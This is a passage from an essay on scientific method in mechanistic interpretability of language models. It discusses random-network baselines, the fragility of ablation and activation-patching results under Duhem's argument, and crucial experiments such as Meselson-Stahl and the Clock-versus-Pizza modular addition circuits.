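*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer's activations correlate with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Several correlations were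 significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe is more interesting because its result is not an error. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can detect traces of words like "awful". The random network's activations therefore contain information about sentiment too. The result shows that a probe's success is not enough to conclude that a network learned to compute sentiment.

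The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same method on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. A low p-value means the trained network differs from random ones in the measured respect. Many rival accounts of the trained network imply the same difference, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

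Researchers can also reinitialise only one block of layers, to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or shuffle the labels, to test whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels. The paper also cites positive results on random networks for circuit discovery and for causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five variants:

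- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise instead of a fixed embedding for each word.

They then drew 100 entries from each SAE and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what activated each one. The same model used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the entry. An entry counts as interpretable if the model can do this well.

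The trained and randomised models got similar scores, while the control stayed near chance. In Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

So a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned. In Mayo's terms, the test is not severe, because that claim would very probably have passed even if it were false. Heap and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Many of the entries from the random models respond to one word that really is in the text, such as "small" or "tasks". Multiplying activations by a random matrix moves these features to new directions without destroying them, so an SAE can still recover them.

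Heap and colleagues found that a different measurement, how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens, did separate the models. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised ones. Some entries in the trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. SAE researchers who want to claim that they have found a learned concept should therefore test for this kind of generality, a test that single-word entries would fail.

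Researchers can also randomize the dictionary and leave the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether SAEs beat random baselines. If a dictionary of random directions could match a trained SAE's score, that score would be no evidence that the SAE had found the directions the network uses.

### Circuits from resampled data

A circuit can be better than random even if much of its detail depends on the particular prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this dependence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. For each model and task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran an automated circuit search on each.

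The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.561 when prompts were resampled with replacement, 0.790 with freshly generated datasets, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. At 0.561, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Resampling probably gives a lower average because it repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third, so each search uses fewer distinct prompts.

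Part of the instability comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the faster approximations that most automated searches use, the standard deviation exceeded the mean in many cases.

The circuit found also depends on choices of method. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting produced a circuit of 10 connections and another a circuit of 28. They disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, but shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Overlaps were just as small for indirect object identification in the same model. These are less troubling because the circuits, which had at most 12 connections, disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and should not have been accepted anyway.

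The study covers only one family of automated searches, and a circuit traced by hand, like Wang and colleagues', may be more stable. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They add that some of the instability may be noise that better estimates would remove, so it doesn't prove that several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

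### Confidence bounds and audit checklists

Another source of error is the decision to stop. Researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and stop when it looks good, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fixed the number of runs beforehand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least 95%, however often the researcher looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends this far on either side of the average after n runs:

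√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6 · 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 2,000 runs the margin is 0.070. The corresponding formula for a number of runs fixed in advance gives 0.030, so being free to check the results along the way more than doubles the margin. A second version adjusts to how much the scores vary, and it narrowed the margin to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small.

Those experiments used circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification. Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt and measured the share of the original logit difference that this recovered. To certify a recovery of at least 0.90, 102 runs were enough for the 13-head circuit and 110 were enough for a circuit of only three name-mover heads.

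The claim that these heads recover at least 90% of the behaviour has thus passed a severe test, but the test doesn't establish that the mechanism consists of 13 heads rather than three, because both circuits pass. Wang and colleagues' opposite experiment strengthens this point, since removing their three name movers hardly lowered the logit difference. Asiaee states that a certificate covers only the chosen measure and interventions. In a separate experiment on a small image classifier, one simplified model agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test swapped a tenth of the internal values, and 69% of the time when it swapped half.

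In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers agree on guidelines for checking one another's studies and revise them continuously on a shared platform. Their first suggestions include running the method on random baselines, testing on data outside the original distribution, reporting cases where the explanation fails, and backing up correlations with interventions. They warn against treating such a list as proof that a study is correct.

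Setting thresholds before an analysis does not make a test severe if the description is certain to meet them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets and sets four numerical thresholds in advance. The description was certain to meet three of them. It was built from the model's own weights, so the difference between the two sets of weights had to be zero. Two more thresholds concerned the match between the predicted and measured effects of altering components, and the prediction method guaranteed that these would be equal, apart from rounding. The description could fail the fourth threshold, on behaviour, and missed it by a factor of 1.74. McCann points all this out and then applies the same thresholds to networks trained from other random starting points, where the description could fail. The correlations between predicted and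 measured effects fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, against a threshold of 0.99.

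## Auxiliary assumptions and failed predictions

McCann's description missed the 0.99 threshold on other networks. This could mean that the description does not hold for them, which is the obvious conclusion, or that the prediction relied on a mistaken assumption about how to alter a component or measure the effect. Under the hypothetico-deductive definition, such assumptions are part of k and are taken for granted, which is no longer justified once a prediction has failed.

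### Duhem's argument

Duhem (1954), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a translation of a text from 1906, reasons as follows:

1. A hypothesis h does not entail the predicted result e by itself. Only h together with auxiliary assumptions k₁, k₂, …, kₙ entails it.
2. The experiment shows that e is false.
3. So at least one of h, k₁, k₂, …, kₙ is false.
4. The experiment does not show which.

A failed prediction therefore refutes h and the auxiliary assumptions together, not h alone. The logic is simple, so the argument depends mainly on its first premise, that h predicts nothing observable by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem thought this was true of physics because most interesting hypotheses there concern things nobody can observe, and taken alone they are compatible with any observation. The premise also holds for neural networks, even though every number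 in them is observable. The hypothesis "this head supplies the answer" doesn't specify any numbers, so it predicts none until someone adds assumptions about what happens when the head is missing.

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment on polarized light by Otto Wiener. Franz Neumann had assumed that the light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. Wiener deduced that a beam and its reflection should then produce light and dark bands under certain conditions, but he found no bands. However, Wiener had also assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann could still be right if brightness measures average potential energy instead. A physicist who blames the hypothesis for a failed prediction is assuming that every auxiliary assumption is true, so the conclusion is only as secure as those assumptions.

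Duhem thought that testing a theory was logically simpler in physiology than in physics, and his example is close to an ablation. A physiologist who believes that the front root of a spinal nerve carries the motor fibres can cut it and see whether part of the body loses movement but keeps sensation. An ablation in a network is less direct, because the later components still need some number as input and the researcher has to choose it.

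In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument from groups of physical hypotheses to everything people believe. He held that a failed prediction counts against the whole web of beliefs, including mathematics and logic, so someone could keep any hypothesis by revising enough of the rest. Duhem's narrower claim is enough for disputes about circuits, because researchers who get an unexpected ablation result suspect only a short list of assumptions, and arithmetic isn't on it.

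### The auxiliaries behind an ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, for example, the model's performance hardly dropped. They kept the claim about these heads and gave up the assumption that no other head would take over. They could defend this choice because they identified the backup heads that took over.

An ablation or patching result usually depends on at least five assumptions.

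| Choice | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | The new activation removes the relevant information and nothing else | Zero may be unlike anything that later layers normally receive |
| Metric | The score rises and falls with the behaviour | A probability near zero can hardly fall any further |
| Prompts | The prompts isolate the task | Altering a different word traces different information |
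| Unit | The mechanism is organised in the units that the researcher alters | Replacing a whole head changes every route out of it |
| No compensation | The rest of the network works as before | Other heads take over |

Researchers have many options for the replacement value alone. Besides zero, an average and a value from another input, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a constant chosen to do the least damage and the result of adding random noise to the input. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) count six choices in the design of an ablation. Researchers must choose the replacement value, the size of the units and the token positions, and whether to alter components, connections or whole paths. They must also decide whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to alter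 the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies Miller and colleagues compared made the same six choices.

### How far the results move

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the results of activation patching depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In their version of the method, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, while others swap the words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the noise method showed a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, in the region where earlier researchers had located factual recall. When they swapped words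 instead, the peak no longer stood out.

They also looked for Wang and colleagues' circuit by patching one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers with either way of corrupting the prompt. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method. Someone who had corrupted only the second "John" might have concluded that two of the name movers play no part in the task.

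In this case there is evidence that noise is the faulty instrument. On normal prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. After a word swap, their attention followed the same pattern with the names exchanged, but under noise they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, the logit difference recovered fully after a word swap but only about halfway under noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information it was supposed to remove. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible.

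The choice of metric can hide a component, as it did with the circuit's two negative name movers. After a word swap, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03, barely enough to count as a detection. One of the two heads went undetected when the effect was measured in probability. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detected, although both were still detectable using the logit difference.

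Miller and colleagues re-examined the well-known 87% faithfulness score of Wang and colleagues' circuit. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit, and also when they inserted activations from single prompts instead of averages. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does.

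The score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The circuit recovers 100% if we divide its average by the full model's, but 137.5% if we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average. Wang and colleagues used the first formula, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. They also found that the score varied widely between sentences, so a good average partly reflects very high scores offsetting very low ones.

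These experiments used older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that fewer connections carry a given behaviour. It tests circuits by giving every connection outside them an activation from a corrupted prompt. When average activations were used instead, accuracy was zero for two circuits that complete Python docstrings, in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but still 0.92 for a third, in Llama 3.2 1B. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with averages, but that the circuits found with patching were less satisfying as explanations.

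Some results stay the same when the ablation method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one too many to every sum. When the researchers ablated a set of attention heads, the models went back to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value tailored to each example. This agreement is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from the replacement value, although all three methods depend on the assumption that whole heads are the right units.

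Changing the replacement value doesn't help with compensation either. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much of the performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. The paper therefore adds a second measure, "kill", which is the effect of patching the circuit itself. Kill equals 1 when patching the circuit does as much damage as patching all the components under study. If a circuit has high faithfulness but a low kill score, either the circuit or something else in the network could perform the task.

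### Attribution graphs

Researchers who use attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), form their hypothesis by studying a substitute for the network they want to explain. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features that are easier to label than neurons. For each prompt, they keep the original attention patterns and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from that of the original MLPs. The graph shows which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because of the corrections, the substitute always gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two compute it in the same way.

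The evidence has to come from experiments on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report several in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They then replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

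If the model had kept answering "Austin", the two-step account might have been wrong, or the substitute's Texas features might not have matched anything the original model uses. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples are mostly successes, so they are a poor guide to how much to trust a graph for a new prompt.

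### Assigning blame

Duhem relied on what he called good sense to decide what to blame for a failed prediction. He admitted that good sense is vague and that two camps can quarrel for a long time, each claiming to have it. Bayes' theorem gives a more definite answer if we assign probabilities to the assumptions. The numbers here are invented.

Let h be the claim that a certain head supplies the answer, and k the assumption that ablating it disturbs nothing else. A researcher gives h a probability of 0.7 and k a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent. She ablates the head and sees no effect.

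| Case | Prior | Probability of no effect | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and k both true | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h true, k false | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| h false, k true | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| both false | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. As Duhem said, the result rules out only the combination of h and k. The probability of h falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and that of k from 0.5 to about 0.29, so she should now think it more likely than not that the ablation disturbed something.

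Her best next step is to check whether the ablation disturbed other parts of the network. If she finds that it did, the probability of h returns to 0.7, because the absence of an effect was then equally likely whether h was true or false. If she finds that it did not, she has refuted h. Repeating the same ablation would not distinguish between the two cases.

Checking the ablation beforehand is better still. If she had done so and started with k at 0.95, the same result would have reduced h to about 0.08. But a colleague who started with h at 0.95 and k at 0.5 would end with h at 0.89 and k at 0.06. So someone who is attached to a circuit can go on blaming the method without violating the theorem, at least for a while. The colleague's earlier evidence for the circuit probably came from the same kind of ablation, though, so it now deserves less trust too.

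### Networks with known mechanisms

Some of Galileo's critics suggested that his telescope was producing the moons of Jupiter. A good reply was that it showed distant objects on Earth correctly. Interpretability researchers can make a similar check by running their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr compiles such networks, and InterpBench trains them to carry out a specified circuit.

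Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Following InterpBench, they trained a network with a known circuit for indirect object identification. Each method ranked the network's connections by importance. The score is the probability that a connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The benchmark also measures faithfulness in ordinary models at ten circuit sizes. The last column below gives the average gap between the circuit and GPT-2 small on the same task. Attribution patching is a fast approximation to patching every connection in turn.

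| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Gap in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, activations from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| A more accurate version of the previous method | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but it did worse than random ranking on the network with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

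Of the two simpler versions of attribution patching, the one using altered prompts found much more faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but the one using averages did slightly better on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues also used altered prompts to measure faithfulness, which gave circuits found that way an advantage. A method can thus get a high faithfulness score partly because the search and the test share auxiliary assumptions.

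The comparison above is a limited check because it uses one small network with a known circuit. A method that works there may fail on an ordinary model, where nobody built in a tidy mechanism. Trusting the method on both requires another auxiliary assumption, just as trusting the telescope required assuming that it works the same way on the sky as on Earth.

Even when a network's circuit is known, which connections count as part of it depends on the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues discuss a Tracr network that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with zero destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input preserves the information, so the connection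 seems irrelevant. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit using activations from other inputs but compared the results with the circuit defined by zero ablation, and three automatic methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the comparison, and had every method rank connections directly, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

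Some ablations therefore disagree because they test different hypotheses, not because the instrument is in error. Inserting averages in the name task takes as given that the model knows it should produce a name, and tests only how it picks the right one. Inserting zeros also tests how the model knows to produce a name. A researcher who reports "the circuit" without specifying the ablation has left part of the hypothesis unstated.

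### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to make such assumptions explicit. They point to economics, where someone who claims that one thing causes another has to state the conditions under which the data support that conclusion. These are known as identification assumptions. For activation patching, they include the assumptions that the circuit covers every causal pathway and that patching does not activate dormant ones. Lin and Liu propose that every paper making a causal claim about model internals should

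1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal,
2. name the strategy that supports it,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each,
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it, and
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part and four did not state any. They say five of the papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim requires. But they chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. A larger audit of 30 papers had two coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on identification assumptions in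 any of the 30, but they could not check the main texts. Their agreement about which papers disclosed any assumptions was only slightly better than chance.

Some of the audit's descriptions are wrong or doubtful. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. They say the team never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways, although the circuit includes backup heads. They record no test that could have counted against the circuit, but the team's completeness test could have, and partly did. Lin and Liu also credit a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues with exposing a false assumption about patching, but later list it among the papers that relied on that assumption.

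As Lin and Liu say, the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. They also concede that a compulsory section could become boilerplate. The errors about Wang and colleagues suggest that an auditor looking for a labelled list can also miss assumptions that researchers tested but didn't label. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, it would be more useful to report the 87% next to the scores from other reasonable ablations.

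## Crucial experiments between rival mechanisms

Philosophers call an experiment crucial if rival hypotheses predict different outcomes. A failed prediction is harder to blame on the ablation if a rival account, tested in the same way, predicted the result correctly.

### Bacon's fingerpost

The idea goes back to the English philosopher Francis Bacon. In *The new Organon* (1620), he described observations that show an investigator which of two possible causes to accept. He called them *instantiae crucis*, or "instances of the fingerpost", after the signposts that stand where roads fork.

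One of Bacon's examples is the tides. The sea might slosh back and forth like water in a basin, or it might rise and fall in place like boiling water. If it sloshes, a flood on one shore means an ebb on another. Travellers reported that floods came to Florida and Spain at the same time, but Bacon saw that this did not rule out sloshing, since water pouring in from the Indian Ocean could flood both sides of the Atlantic at once. He therefore proposed checking the Pacific as well. If Peru and China also had their floods at that hour, the water could not have come from another sea, and the sloshing account would be false.

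Bacon noticed that this argument assumes a motionless earth. He then listed three ways the sea might rise in place, dismissed two without a test, and proposed an experiment only for the last, a magnetic pull from above. In the modern explanation, the gravity of the moon and sun drives waves around the ocean basins. This explanation combines elements of the two accounts he had treated as mutually exclusive.

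### Duhem's second argument

It is tempting to read a crucial experiment as a proof by elimination. For two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, the proof would run:

1. Either H₁ or H₂ is true.
2. If H₁ is true, the experiment gives result e.
3. If H₂ is true, the experiment does not give e.
4. The experiment gives e.
5. So H₂ is false.
6. So H₁ is true.

Duhem objected to step 5 because an auxiliary assumption could be at fault instead of H₂. In his second argument, he grants step 5 and disputes the first premise. Two hypotheses in physics, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry, nearly always leave room for a third option. Refuting H₂ proves H₁ only if the list of rivals is complete, and a physicist can never be sure of that.

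Duhem's example is the speed of light. Newton and his followers thought light was a stream of projectiles, which implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Huygens, Young and Fresnel thought it was waves in an ether, which implied the reverse. François Arago proposed measuring the difference, and in 1850 Léon Foucault did so with a rotating mirror. His apparatus produced a colourless spot of light and a greenish one. The greenish spot would appear on the left if light was faster in water and on the right if it was faster in air. It appeared on the right, as the wave theory implied.

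Arago had assumed that if light is not a body, it must be a wave in the ether. Duhem objected that James Clerk Maxwell had since shown that light might equally be a periodic electrical disturbance, a possibility nobody had considered in 1850. Physicists today describe light with quantum theory, which Duhem had not considered either.

### Three ways to copy DNA

The philosopher Marcel Weber accepts Duhem's logic but thinks it proves little, because scientists don't have to rely on deduction alone. He makes his case in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009) with an experiment Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl carried out in 1957.

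James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed in 1953 that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other. They suggested that a cell copies DNA by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. The physicist and biologist Max Delbrück doubted this because the strands would have to untwist extremely fast. By the time of the experiment, biologists were considering three mechanisms.

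Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen until their DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary, light nitrogen and took samples as they multiplied. They spun each sample in an ultracentrifuge in a dense salt solution, which forms a density gradient. The DNA collects in a band where the solution matches its density, and each mechanism would produce different bands.

| Mechanism | What a new molecule contains | Bands after one generation | Bands after two generations |
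|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative (Watson and Crick) | one old strand and one new strand | intermediate only | intermediate and light |
| Conservative (Gunther Stent) | new material only; the old molecule stays whole | heavy and light | heavy and light |
| Dispersive (Delbrück) | scattered pieces of old and new material | intermediate only | one band, between intermediate and light |

After one generation, Meselson and Stahl saw a single band of DNA of intermediate density. After two, that band was in the same place and a light band had also appeared. The density gradient was very nearly linear, and the intermediate band lay exactly halfway between the positions of heavy and light DNA, so its DNA contained equal amounts of heavy and light nitrogen.

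These results match only the semi-conservative row, but the match depends on an assumption that nobody could test in 1957, that each band consisted of single DNA molecules. If an old, heavy molecule stuck end to end to a new, light one, the pair would also float halfway, and the conservative mechanism could still be true. Meselson and Stahl's needles had also broken the DNA into much shorter pieces than they thought, but this doesn't affect density. They cautiously limited their published conclusion to the distribution of the nitrogen, though both privately thought that Watson and Crick were right. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe ruled out the end-to-end pairs by breaking the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves and finding that its density stayed the same.

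### Inference to the best explanation

Weber holds that the experiment was already strong evidence in 1957, before Rolfe's test. Elimination can't explain why, because it relies on the assumption that was then untested. He argues that Mayo's severe testing can't either, since Meselson and Stahl had not ruled out a serious error. Even Rolfe's result would not satisfy a determined critic, who could suppose that the chemical links joining the molecules were strong enough to survive the sound waves.

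He turns instead to inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the data. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he separates the "loveliest" explanation, which would give the most understanding, from the likeliest. Scientists are still trying to find out how likely each explanation is, so they use loveliness as a guide. For example, wind or a prankster could have made a print shaped exactly like a bear's paw, but a passing bear explains it better.

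For Weber, a good explanation in biology describes a mechanism, in the sense of Machamer, Darden and Craver. The mechanism that explains the bands includes the copying of DNA, the heavy nitrogen, the transfer to the light medium, the salt gradient and the centrifuge. Weber calls this the experimental mechanism. If the copying is semi-conservative, this mechanism explains the bands without further assumptions. If it is conservative, we must also assume that old and new molecules stick together, and the conservative hypothesis gives no reason why they would.

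In Weber's view, this also deals with the untested assumption. Scientists do not need to establish that the bands are single molecules before inferring how cells copy DNA, because they infer both at once, as parts of the structure that explains the data. He also thinks it does not matter whether the hypothesis came before the data. He says the bands would have supported semi-conservative copying just as well if someone had designed the hypothesis to fit them, which Zahar and Worrall would dispute.

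Duhem's second argument applies here in the form of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection, that the best explanation on the list may still be false because the true one is missing. Sherrilyn Roush has answered that this list was complete, since a new molecule must contain all, some or none of an original strand. Weber disagrees, because a cell could, for example, destroy the original molecule completely and make two new ones. He argues more modestly that any serious candidate had to preserve the sequence of bases and fit what chemists knew about the double helix. These constraints left very few options, and only one of them also explained the bands.

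The weak point in Weber's account is the inference from an explanation's being lovely to its being true. He claims only that this inference is right often enough to be useful, and a single success doesn't show how often it is right. Still, the conservative hypothesis plainly had to be rescued from the evidence, unlike its rival. Weber also thinks his account is compatible with Bayes' theorem, because a judgement about what a mechanism would produce can help set P(e | h).

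### Crucial and decisive experiments

Much of the dispute over crucial experiments disappears if they do not have to settle which theory is right. *Crucial Experiments Vindicated* distinguishes crucial experiments, which confirm one theory and disconfirm its rivals, from decisive ones, which give sufficient reason to accept or reject a theory. By this standard, Foucault's experiment was crucial without being decisive. Its result, that light travels more slowly in water than in air, can also be stated in terms that favour neither theory, so it outlasted both. Cassini (2023), in *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments*, argues that the usual case against crucial experiments rests on confusing them with decisive ones.

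In an example with invented numbers, two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, each have a prior of 0.45, and the remaining 0.10 covers all the explanations nobody has thought of. The result has a probability of 0.95 under H₁ and 0.02 under H₂.

| Probability of the result under unlisted hypotheses | Posterior of H₁ | Posterior of H₂ | Posterior of unlisted hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
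| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

H₂ is nearly ruled out in both cases. How strongly we should believe H₁ depends on the unlisted hypotheses, which the experiment was not designed to test.

### The Clock

Researchers have run several such experiments on small networks that do arithmetic. The best known concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 rounds of training to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

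Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network computes the sum in three steps, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa).
2. It combines the two points with trigonometric identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

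With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high at all of them.

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights and activations. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. By most standards this is strong evidence for their account, but they did not compare it with another that also used circles, because nobody had proposed one.

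### The Pizza

A few months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary, learned attention, while the other had constant attention, which it could not use to multiply one input by the other. Both kinds learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles.

The team called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, and named the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, at

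cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their averages on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the average. The cosine factor may be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side of the centre, so the network needs an absolute value. MLPs with the common ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero, can compute one easily. *On the geometry and topology of representations (2025)* locates the difference between the two mechanisms at the output of attention, where the Clock has the sum of the angles and the Pizza has the sum of the vectors.

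The final scores differ by one factor:

- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both averages fall on the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so a Pizza network with only this one circle can't distinguish the two pairs, while a Clock network can. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

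The Pizza also uses only the sum of the two points, so the same small change to either point must have the same effect on the scores. In the Clock, the effect of changing one point depends on where the other is. Zhong and colleagues used both differences as tests.

| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Network with learned attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects on a score (1 = same direction) | generally below 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
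| Share of the variation in correct answers' scores that remains when a − b is fixed | typically 0.4 to 1 | typically 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only one circle left | the same for every a − b | fails for some a − b | the same for every a − b | zero for some a − b |

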